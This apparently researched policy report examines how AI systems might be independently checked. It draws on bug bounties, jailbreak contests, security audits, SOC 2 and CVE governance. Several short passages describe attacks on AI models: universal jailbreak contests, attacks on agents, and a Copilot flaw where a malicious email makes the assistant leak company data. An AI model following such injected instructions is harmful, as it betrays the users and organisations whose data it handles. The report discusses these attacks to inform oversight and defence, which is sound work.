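In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, introduced a voluntary safe harbor for AI research. According to HackerOne, organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties pursue claims. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* notes that the safe harbor covers only systems the organization owns or controls. A start-up that builds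 on another company's model therefore can't give researchers permission to attack that model.

The safe harbor is worth having, but it is weaker than the Swiss ordinance because a developer can decline to adopt it. The US Justice Department has said it won't prosecute good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. That may not help someone who studies biased or harmful answers. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued at the Stanford workshop that the law needs to cover such research explicitly.

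### Bounties and public contests

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that some paid for reports of security flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' data, but few strongly encouraged research on safety.

Developers have since paid people to report some safety flaws too. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get past a model's safeguards on a whole set of dangerous biology questions. Participants had to apply for a place and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered their findings. It makes sense to keep a working jailbreak secret, but there is much less reason to stop participants from saying whether they succeeded. If they can't say, the public can't tell from their silence whether anyone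 got past the safeguards.

Anthropic published more about its own contests. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of its safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, it put a more practical version online for about a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The versions differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a good reason not to treat one failed round of attacks as proof that safeguards work.

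An organizer can measure how much a failed attack shows by secretly planting flaws. If attackers find eight out of ten planted flaws, they would probably have found most real flaws of a similar kind. If they find only one, readers should give little weight to their failure to find real flaws. The critics should help choose the planted flaws, since an organizer could make them too easy to find.

Public events attract many more people but often give each of them little time. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, 2,244 people tested eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations, in 50-minute sessions. That is enough time to trick a chatbot into making a false claim, but not to find out whether it could help with a complicated cyberattack. A 2025 contest run by the security company Gray Swan lasted about a month and drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 worked,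 or about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

Contests also rely on a lot of unpaid work. Swiss Post's payments in 2019 came to 25 francs for each person who submitted a report. The Open Privacy Research Society's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* says that the Society's share of a later payment for the serious flaws was 2,500 francs. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000, excluding salaries. If rewards stay this small, most serious attacks will come from people with grants or companies with something to sell.

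A fairer arrangement would pay chosen critics for their time whatever they found, with a bonus for confirmed flaws. The money should come from a fund the developer doesn't control, so that critics don't become the developer's contractors. The organizer would also need staff to sort through weak reports. Swiss Post, for example, rejected 84 of the 103 reports it received in three months, according to its *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025).

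### Adversarial collaboration

An open attack works best on a claim that a single counterexample can refute, such as "nobody can get past this safeguard". Many AI disputes are over how much better a model is than the alternatives, which one attack can't settle. Opponents can instead use an adversarial collaboration, in which they design a test together and agree in advance which results would change their minds.

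The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this method and used a version of it in a dispute about money and happiness. He had reported that daily happiness stopped rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. The two men reanalyzed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and concluded that the plateau existed only among the least happy people.

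A broad question is harder to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%, and neither group changed its estimate much. They expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions they could find to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

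The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills would be a better subject. Heidy Khlaaf complained that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing security tools. Anthropic and a critic like her could test the claim as follows:

1. They agree to count serious software flaws that one side finds and the other misses. Anthropic claims that the model will find at least twice as many of these as a security team using existing tools on the same budget.
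2. A third party randomly picks 100 programs from a list that both sides accept. Only previously unknown flaws count, so the model can't have memorized them.
3. Anthropic sets up the model, and the critic chooses the rival team and its tools. Neither can then complain that the other handicapped its side.
4. Judges whom both sides accept check each report without knowing who submitted it. Time spent on false alarms comes out of that side's budget.
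5. Before starting, both sides publish what they will concede. If the model finds at least twice as many flaws and chance is an unlikely explanation, the critic says publicly that Anthropic was right. If it finds fewer than 1.25 times as many, Anthropic withdraws the claim. Anything else is a draw.
6. Both sides get all the data and may publish it once the programs' maintainers have had time to fix the flaws.

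The test would need to turn up enough flaws to show a real difference between the model and the team. If the model found six that the team missed and the team found three that the model missed, that would be almost no evidence that the model was better, because two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. With 40 against 20, they would do so only about 1% of the time. The two sides should therefore agree to add more programs if the first 100 turn up too few flaws. They would still need a separate test of whether the model could break into a well-defended company, which AISI's evaluation also left open.

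## What do security audit firms show about paid assurance?

Companies have paid outsiders to check their computer security for decades, so technically informed people have had time to decide which checks they believe. They tend to be much more impressed by experts who try to break a system and publish what they find than by a certificate that says a company follows good procedures.

### Penetration tests and SOC 2

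In a penetration test, hired hackers try to break into a system. In a code review, experts read a program's source code and look for flaws. Both produce a list of specific weaknesses, usually with a severity rating and advice on fixing each one.

A compliance attestation covers a company's controls, such as a rule that two people must approve every software change. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, created SOC 2, the best-known attestation in American technology. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that an accountant examines a company's controls over customers' data and gives an opinion on whether those controls are suitably designed and work.

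Suppose a company says it closes people's accounts within a day after they leave. A SOC 2 auditor might check the records of 25 departures. If the company had mishandled 5% of all departures, the sample would have a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of containing no failures. A penetration tester would look for one old account that still worked and try to get in with it.

| | Penetration test or code review | SOC 2 examination |
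|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Usually the client, with advice from the testers | The client, which describes its own system and controls |
| Who pays | Usually the client | The client |
| Who reads the report | The client's engineers, and sometimes its customers or the public | Customers and business partners who know enough about the system |
| What a pass means | These testers found nothing serious in the time they had | The controls were well designed and, in the longer "Type 2" report, worked over a period of months |

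Neither kind of pass means that the system is secure. According to the AICPA's magazine, the word "compliance" never appears in SOC 2 examinations, although companies use it to market them.

### The TrueCrypt audit

An audit firm's client can be someone other than the company whose product is under review. TrueCrypt was a free disk encryption program with anonymous developers. According to NCC Group's *iSEC Completes TrueCrypt Audit*, tens of millions of people had relied on it for nearly a decade. After the Snowden leaks of 2013, many of them wondered whether it contained a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let someone read their files.

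Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and the security researcher Kenneth White raised money from the public for an audit of the encryption software TrueCrypt. Their Open Crypto Audit Project chose the questions and hired the security firm iSEC Partners, part of NCC Group. *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Security Assessment* (Junestam and Guigo, 2014) reports that the first phase found 11 issues, none of high severity. NCC Group said the public version of the report differed only in a few corrected misspellings and the removal of the consultants' phone numbers. OpenAI, by contrast, removed most of the quotations from the Hugging Face investigators' report.

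TrueCrypt's developers abandoned it in May 2014 without giving specific reasons, according to Softpedia's *TrueCrypt Audit Completed, 2 High Severity Issues Found*. If they had been the auditors' client, the audit would probably have ended there. Instead, a second team examined the cryptography and published Balducci, Devlin and Ritter (2015), *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Cryptographic Review*. The team found four vulnerabilities, two of high severity, but according to Threatpost none let an attacker get around the encryption. One of the high-severity vulnerabilities might let an attacker learn secrets from tiny differences in how long the encryption took.

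In *Truecrypt report*, Green (2015) concluded that TrueCrypt was relatively well designed and that the auditors had found no evidence of deliberate backdoors. Schneier (2015), an influential cryptographer, called the results good in *TrueCrypt Security Audit Completed* and saw no reason to stop using the program. The auditors were more cautious. One told Threatpost that a deliberate backdoor is difficult to identify, and the audit report's opening pages include a warning that NCC Group's services do not guarantee security.

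The warning proved justified in September 2015, when James Forshaw of Google found two more flaws in TrueCrypt's Windows driver, which the first phase had covered. The worse one let somebody who already had limited access to a computer take full control of it. Because the audit was public, anyone could see that competent people had looked at that code and missed the flaw. This is embarrassing for the auditors, but readers can learn from it how much an audit like this can miss.

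### DigiNotar and the browser makers

A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it accepts. In 2011, almost any authority on the list could issue a certificate for any website, so one careless company could put visitors to any site at risk. To stay on the list, authorities had to pass regular audits, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves.

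DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed audits by PwC. In the summer of 2011, a hacker broke in and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The security company Fox-IT investigated and found basic failures. The servers it examined had no antivirus software, the public web servers ran outdated programs, and a single weak password opened all the servers that made certificates.

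DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not warn the public. The news came out in late August, after Chrome warned a Gmail user in Iran. Chrome could do this because Google had built into it a list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's sites. This simple automatic check caught a problem that a professional audit had missed. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

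In 2016, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also punished an auditor. Mozilla had concluded that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, was backdating certificates to get around a deadline for retiring a weak algorithm. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign and announced that it would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had failed to detect the problems.

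Browser makers' power to reject auditors reduces what an auditor can gain from leniency. The certificate authority still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, but it needs a report that browser makers will accept, so a rejected auditor is of no use to it. The threat of rejection is credible because browser makers suffer when an authority fails and don't need its money. It is also limited, since Mozilla rejected only one of the firm's offices, after the bad audits had done their damage.

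### How Certificate Transparency works

Google engineers responded to failures like DigiNotar's by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets people see which certificates authorities have issued. Chrome has required all new certificates from public authorities to comply since April 2018. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a nearly finished copy to several public logs, which different organizations run.
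2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add the entry, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate. A browser that enforces the system rejects a certificate without enough of them, so an authority that skips the logs has made something almost useless.
4. The log hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps combining pairs until a single hash remains. It signs and publishes this final hash. Anyone who kept an earlier one can check that the log has only added entries since then and has not changed or deleted any.
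5. Website owners and researchers search the logs. An owner who finds a certificate that nobody at the company requested can have it canceled and ask browser makers to investigate.

The pairing lets people check an entry without downloading the whole log. Suppose a log holds certificates A, B, C and D. To prove that C is there, the log supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone can then compute the final hash and check that it matches the published one. For a log with a billion certificates, the proof would need only about 30 hashes.

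In September 2015, Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. The issuer was Symantec, one of the biggest authorities and a much larger company than DigiNotar. Symantec said its staff had issued 23 certificates for testing without the site owners' knowledge. Google wrote that it found more in the logs with a few minutes of work. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 for real websites and 2,458 for unregistered web addresses. Symantec's auditors had not exposed any of this, and its first investigation had missed most of it.

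Public evidence helps only if someone checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare, which offers its own customers a log-monitoring service, admitted that it had overlooked them. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of a log to different people, so those who monitor the logs have to compare what they see. The logs also don't cover weak passwords or missing antivirus software, so browser makers still require audits.

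### Payment cards

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require businesses that handle card data to meet a security standard called PCI DSS. Large businesses typically choose and pay an assessor approved by the card companies' standards council.

Heartland, which processed card payments, passed such an assessment in April 2008. Hackers stole about 130 million card numbers from it that year. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, later said the assessors' audits had been "of no value whatsoever". Target had also passed an assessment shortly before hackers stole 40 million card numbers from it in late 2013.

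Carr had an obvious reason to blame someone else, and an assessment in April cannot guarantee that a company is still following the rules in December. But Visa's 2009 defense of the system, that no company had ever been found compliant at the time of a breach, was not very convincing either. Large companies have so many computers that an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule afterward. If every breach shows only that the company must have stopped complying, no breach can count against the standard or the assessor. An AI evaluator could avoid this problem by stating, when it publishes a reassuring result, what later events would show that the result was wrong.

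### The allegations against Delve

SOC 2 has become popular enough to attract companies that promise quick reports. The AICPA's magazine warned in February 2026 that dozens of software vendors were marketing reports in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign the reports, but some refer clients to small firms that can. "You just know it's a template," said Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman, adding that any five of their reports would be identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman and the other firms in the article compete with these cheaper services, so they have a commercial interest in criticizing them.

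The next month, an anonymous writer made much more serious accusations against one vendor, the start-up Delve. DeepDelver's *Delve* alleged that the company had fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and had written conclusions that auditors simply signed. Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of former customers working from a leaked spreadsheet. The group said that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. According to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance company, the draft reports contained test results before clients had submitted any evidence.

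Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve disputed the allegations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Delve has since left the start-up program Y Combinator, which suggests that people took the accusations seriously but does not prove them. No court or regulator is known to have confirmed the central claim of fabrication, and most of the coverage traces back to the same anonymous source.

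Identical wording is weak evidence of fraud, because honest auditors also reuse standard text. Test results written before the tests took place would be very hard to explain innocently. Whatever the truth about Delve, the case reveals a weakness in restricted reports. Each customer sees only the report on its own supplier, so it cannot tell that hundreds of others look the same. Outsiders could compare the reports only after a leak. If the allegations are true, customers who relied on the reports may also face legal liability, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

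The AICPA already has accountants review one another's work, and it has told these reviewers to examine SOC 2 work more closely. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, explains that checking one file is often not enough. When reviewers see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may compare about five examinations led by different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewers will probably conclude that the work did not meet professional standards. This check is sensible and takes little work, and reviewers of AI evaluators could do the same with an evaluator's reports on different developers.

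### The AICPA and AIUC offering

The AICPA is now applying its model to AI. In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA had partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. Their offering pairs a SOC 2 examination of a company with AIUC-1, a certification for the company's AI agent. The offering is still a pilot, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

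AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, covering safety, security and privacy among other subjects. Unlike SOC 2, it includes attacks on the product. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC approved, says the tests use thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. Some test for prompt injection, in which text the agent reads, such as a web page, tricks it into following an attacker's instructions. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, which is better than an annual check because AI products change often. But a new model installed the day after a test could run for three months before the next one.

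Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* identifies several weaknesses. The company seeking the certificate decides what counts as an "agent", which agent to submit and which auditor to use. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to those who get it. Cloud Security Alliance adds that AIUC's team also looks for gaps before the assessment and helps clients fix them, so AIUC is judging work on which it has advised.

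AIUC's founders reply that, as insurers, they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of AIUC's income comes from certificates and how much of the insured risk it bears itself. AIUC could make the argument more convincing by publishing both figures, along with the share of applicants that fail.

Many of the people who speak well of the new offering have something to gain from it. Desai (2026) called it promising in *Schellman CEO*, which discloses that her firm sells this kind of work. KPMG, which also sells assurance services, has had one of its own agents certified and is joining AIUC's consortium. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, a contributor says most people who present the results of AI evaluations to customers copy the SOC format and write something like a SOC 3, the short summary version. A skeptic would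 want the full results, though a summary may suit a busy purchasing department.

The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) lists a comment deadline of January 15, 2027, and KPMG expects the changes to cover AI.

Demand for such work could grow quickly. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House they will hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. But the promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai points out that the underlying agreement does not define who is qualified or what independence requires. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Chicago Tribune, 2026) makes a similar complaint, that the Illinois law relies on a profession that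 does not exist.

*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a column by an auditor, argues for rules that would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. The recent history of SOC 2 suggests that this concern is reasonable, though established firms would benefit from rules that kept out cheap competitors.

### What AI evaluators can copy

Outsiders who can pay for good testers can already commission a TrueCrypt-style audit of any AI model that the public can use. But even with the model's weights, the testers could not read it as Junestam and Guigo read source code, because nobody yet knows how to work out everything a model can do from its billions of numbers.

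Accountants' rules on independence would be useful for AI too. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, which is about auditors who work with software vendors, warns against any arrangement that limits an auditor's ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or communicate problems. By that standard, the Hugging Face investigation had a clear independence problem because OpenAI set the dates and the questions. Many other evaluations of unreleased models would have one too.

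AI also has no equivalent of the browser makers, who can reject a bad auditor's reports with serious consequences. Large customers, cloud companies and government purchasing offices could play this role by refusing to buy a model unless an evaluator they accept has tested it. They would have to be willing to go without a popular model. Cloud companies are poor candidates when they have invested in the developer or build models themselves.

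A public log could establish some facts about AI, such as which version of a model an evaluator tested. A developer could log a hash of each model version before releasing it, and evaluators could log the hash of the version they received. If a developer later cited an evaluation of a different version, anyone could notice. A website owner who searches certificate logs knows which certificates are genuine, but nobody can tell from a log entry whether an AI model is dangerous. Others would still have to judge the quality of the evaluator's test.

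The biggest obstacle to copying security audits is that AI evaluation has no settled criteria. When Forshaw reported the TrueCrypt flaws, other programmers could confirm them, fix them and check that the fix worked. Reporting that a model solved 40% of a set of biology problems doesn't show how much the model would help a real attacker, and experts disagree about what score should cause alarm. A pass is even harder to interpret, because the evaluators may simply have failed to draw out the model's full abilities. If accountants used a checklist for such questions, the answers would look more settled than they are.

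They could do a good job on questions about procedure, such as who had access to a model, whether the company ran the tests it had promised, and whether managers approved a release before seeing the results. These questions have fairly clear answers in a company's records, and accountants know how to sample records and spot missing ones. A report that combines such an audit with technical tests should give a separate conclusion for each, so that a developer can't use excellent paperwork to vouch for a model that nobody has tested properly.

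## What does the governance of the CVE vulnerability list show?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that has given software flaws standard names since 1999. For example, the worse of the two flaws that James Forshaw found in TrueCrypt is listed as CVE-2015-7358. The people who run the list have had to decide who may add an entry, what to do when a company denies that its product is flawed, and who pays for the list. Anyone running a shared record of AI evaluations would face the same questions.

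A CVE number is only a name for a reported software flaw. Before the list existed, several companies might describe the same flaw in different words, and their customers had to work out whether the warnings were about one flaw or several. A shared number prevents that confusion, but it doesn't show how serious a flaw is or guarantee that the flaw is real.

### One flaw, from discovery to record

The free program curl and its library, libcurl, transfer data over the internet, and roughly thirty billion copies of libcurl are in use. In early June 2026, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, in a collaboration with OpenAI, finished a week-long study of curl's code that produced a list of 22 issues. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, reported that curl's team had by then confirmed one of them as a vulnerability (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*).

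On June 8, the curl team reserved the number CVE-2026-11564. A program that uses libcurl can tell it to stop using the operating system's list of trusted certificate authorities and accept only a shorter list. On some Apple and Windows systems, libcurl could keep using the system's list, so the program might connect to a website it should have refused. The team described the flaw in an advisory, curl's *Native CA trust persist* (2026), on June 24 and released a fixed version the same week. The official entry, CVE Program's *Native CA trust persist* (2026), appeared on July 3. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11564* (2026) credits the discovery to Filipe Casal of Trail of Bits, in collaboration with OpenAI.

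The entry came nine days after the advisory. The program's current rules allow at most 72 hours, so even a careful team can miss the deadline by several days.

### Who decides what goes on the list

Nearly 500 organizations, called CVE numbering authorities (CNAs), assign CVE numbers and write the entries. Many are companies that catalog flaws in their own products. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* outlines the hierarchy above the CNAs, and MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* identifies the program's sponsor.

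| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Sponsors the program and oversees one branch of it |
| MITRE, a nonprofit | Runs the program from day to day, oversees another branch, and assigns numbers when no other authority covers a product |
| CVE Board | Approves the rules and any exceptions, and can remove a numbering authority |
| Roots, such as the software company Red Hat | Supervise groups of numbering authorities and hear disputes |
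| Numbering authorities | Assign numbers and publish entries within an agreed scope |

A company that catalogs flaws in its own products has a reason to leave some out, but it also knows those products best. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) therefore give the company the first chance to assign a number, but not the final decision. If a flaw is already public and the company refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a root must judge whether the flaw is real. If it is, the root has 72 hours to get another authority, often an "authority of last resort" such as MITRE, to assign a number. If the flaw is still secret and the company denies that it exists, the finder has to go through the dispute process.

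Two other rules would suit AI evaluation. One is that a company loses its first chance to handle a request if it won't consider it until the finder accepts terms that would make it harder to publish an entry. Swiss Post would probably have lost its first chance because of its 2019 terms. The other is that other authorities should accept a company's admission of a flaw but can review a denial. This makes sense because companies rarely gain by inventing flaws in their own products.

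Anyone can dispute a CVE entry. Under the CVE Program's first dispute policy (2022), the numbering authority had three business days to acknowledge a complaint and normally five more to decide. The losing side could appeal to the root, then to the top-level root, and finally to a Council of Roots. An invalid entry may be marked "rejected" and withdrawn with an explanation. An entry may instead stay in place with a "disputed" tag and the objection added.

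CVE entries are rarely rejected or disputed once they are public. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted about 40,000 entries with 2025 numbers. Authorities had rejected 85 of them after publication, and 120 carried the disputed tag. He suggested that most entries may be fine, or that the process for challenging them may be so tiresome that few people bother. The counts can't show which explanation is right, so an AI evaluator shouldn't present a low number of complaints as evidence of quality.

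The CVE Board's minutes show disagreement about how to handle entries that stay disputed forever. One suggestion was to have a group with several perspectives make the final decision, but other participants preferred to show readers both sides. Showing both sides seems better for AI, where experts often disagree for good reasons, as long as someone still removes plainly false claims.

### How the process treated curl

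In July 2019, a researcher reported a bug in the curl option that sets how long to wait before retrying a failed transfer. Curl converts the wait from seconds to milliseconds by multiplying it by 1,000. If the result is too large to store on a 64-bit machine, only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴ is left. If someone asked curl to wait 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds, about 585 million years, it would therefore retry after 384 milliseconds.

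Curl's developers decided this was a bug and not a security problem, and fixed it within two days. Nobody would normally ask for such a wait, and an attacker who could change the command could do much worse with it.

Four years later, an anonymous person obtained an entry for the same bug, CVE-2020-19909. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores to CVE entries, rated it 9.8 out of 10. Stenberg (2023) complained in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* that other sites were repeating the score. Nobody had told curl's team about the entry until a user mentioned it on a mailing list.

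Stenberg asked MITRE to reject the entry. MITRE refused, arguing that the overflow could cause a denial of service by making curl retry too often. It did tag the entry as disputed and add a note with both views. According to *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (Stenberg, 2023), the NVD told him that its policy was to assume the worst when information was missing. The NVD then cut the score to 3.3. The policy avoids understating real dangers, but it let an anonymous person create a critical alert with one vague sentence.

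Curl became a numbering authority in January 2024, mainly to stop this from happening again. Later that month, MITRE published another entry about curl, CVE-2023-52071, which an anonymous person had requested in December. Stenberg asked MITRE to reject it, and MITRE replied that the entry deserved a number and that rejecting it might lead the reporter to start a dispute. Curl escalated the matter through Red Hat, its root, and MITRE rejected the entry in February. Stenberg learned of the rejection from someone in an online discussion.

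The process therefore corrected one entry only partly, and corrected the other only after curl had gained a position inside the system. MITRE had issued the second number itself, so it was reviewing its own decision. Stenberg thinks the system protects honest reporters from dishonest companies but does too little about bad reports. He has a point, but giving companies full control would be worse, because some would keep real flaws off the list.

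In 2026, a reporter disputed curl's refusal to assign a CVE number to a bug that made curl accept the wrong certificate when a web address began with a dot. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg explained that the internet's domain name system (DNS) doesn't allow such addresses, so an attack would need a series of very unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which contacted curl in February, asked for its reasons again in May and June, and upheld curl's decision on June 24, more than four months after the dispute began.

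MITRE mostly repeated curl's reasoning in its ruling, which made the case look less close than it was. Curl's team had called the risk "lower than LOW", which sounds more like a reason for a low severity rating than for no entry. Stenberg argued that every entry creates work for security teams around the world. It does, but any company could use the same argument to keep an embarrassing flaw off the list. At least the original discussion is public, so outsiders can judge for themselves.

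Vendors don't always win disputes over CVE entries. In one case described in the CVE Board's minutes, a numbering authority disputed a vendor's decision on behalf of a researcher and published the entry itself.

### The April 2025 funding scare

On April 15, 2025, MITRE confirmed that government funding for CVE would run out the next day. Existing entries would stay online, but MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that it would not add new ones (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025), and the extension lasted 11 months.

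The danger was that CISA, a single agency in the middle of budget cuts, could halt a worldwide system by failing to renew one contract. There is no sign that it had used its money to influence entries. An evaluator whose funder never interferes could still face the same problem.

Several groups prepared alternatives. Members of the CVE Board started the nonprofit CVE Foundation to give the program an independent home, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). In May, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a vulnerability database it had already been building. Luxembourg's computer emergency center, CIRCL, launched GCVE, a system in which separate organizations can issue numbers without waiting for a central body.

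More lists could bring back the confusion of having several names for one flaw, which CVE ended. GCVE reduces this problem by reusing existing numbers, so CVE-2026-9545 becomes GCVE-0-2026-9545. GCVE's *CVE-2026-9545* (2026) also includes a grade for the authority that wrote the entry. Here that was curl, which got a D, with 49 points out of 100. Grading the people who keep the records is a good idea, but a grade can mislead if it mainly rewards filling in every field. Curl's team leaves the standard severity score blank because it doesn't think one number can fit every use of its software.

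CISA argued on its website that the CVE program's future belonged with the agency, which it called a "neutral steward." The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reported that CISA and Board members were debating who should lead the program. A commentator in Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* claimed that the CVE Foundation had lined up more than enough money to take over a $40 million contract, but this is one person's account.

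The immediate funding problem now seems to be over. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that CVE appeared to have become a protected line in CISA's budget. However, daily.dev's summary of the article adds that even Board members could not see how the contract worked, so the Board can approve every rule without knowing what terms might end the funding.

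As of late 2026, CISA still sponsors the CVE program and MITRE still runs it. In June, supporters planned to write CISA's role into law through the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make the program slower to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law would make it harder to drop CVE by accident but would also tie the list more closely to one government.

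### AI finds flaws faster than people can assess them

Starks (2026) wrote in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that the program had published just over 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September, and that AI had added to the increase. By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. If both counts used the same method, entries arrived about twice as fast in those two months as earlier in the year.

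Curl's experience suggests that checking vulnerability reports is harder to scale than assigning CVE numbers. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. Its team was getting more than one report a day, and many were good. The team can get a CVE number with a single automated request, so the program can issue far more of them without hiring anyone, but skilled people still have to decide whether a report describes a real vulnerability. AI evaluators should expect the same difficulty if they invite the public to submit findings, since AI can write a plausible report much faster than an expert can check it.

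CISA has responded with a plan for a "Quality Era". Experts who spoke to Starks supported the aims but doubted the plan. Tom Alrich, who works on standard names for software, said that a growing share of new entries lack an identifier that a computer can use to match the flaw to a product. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but did not publish them.

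### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

CVE's most visible failure happened at a different institution, NIST, the standards agency that adopted Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies new CVE entries within about an hour. NVD analysts then add severity scores and lists of affected products, which many companies use to decide what to fix first.

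The analysts are contractors, and their contract lapsed in February 2024. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), work then almost stopped, and by June about 13,000 entries were waiting. NIST had promised to clear them by the end of September, which would have meant processing about 6,200 a month, since new ones kept coming. NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. By the end of 2025, the backlog had passed 27,000.

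NIST had no strategic plan for the database. CISA began adding much of the same information to entries in May 2024, but NIST did not finish changing its system to use CISA's work until March 2025, because the old system would have credited that work to NIST's analysts. It was sensible to want the source labeled correctly, but users would have been better off with CISA's data and a clear note about its source.

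In April, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyze every entry. It now prioritizes certain groups, such as flaws that attackers are known to be using, and has moved most of its old backlog into a "Not Scheduled" category. NIST said it had analyzed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but that submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. Making this change was more honest than setting another unrealistic deadline, but it leaves users to assess many flaws themselves.

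The distributed part of the system kept working while the central part fell behind. An AI registry that relied on one office to judge every finding would probably develop a backlog too. It would also struggle to rate findings consistently. When the inspector general's staff independently scored the severity of vulnerabilities, their scores were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts get months of training and that it double-checks their scores. But trained people at different organizations can disagree widely too. Stenberg (2024), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*, complained that CISA had scored one flaw 9.1, or critical, after the curl project had rated it low.

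### Registries for AI flaws and findings

CVE already covers some AI products. Its rules forbid numbering authorities from refusing to assign a CVE number only because a product uses AI. In 2025, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw that could let an attacker use a malicious email to make its Copilot assistant leak a company's data.

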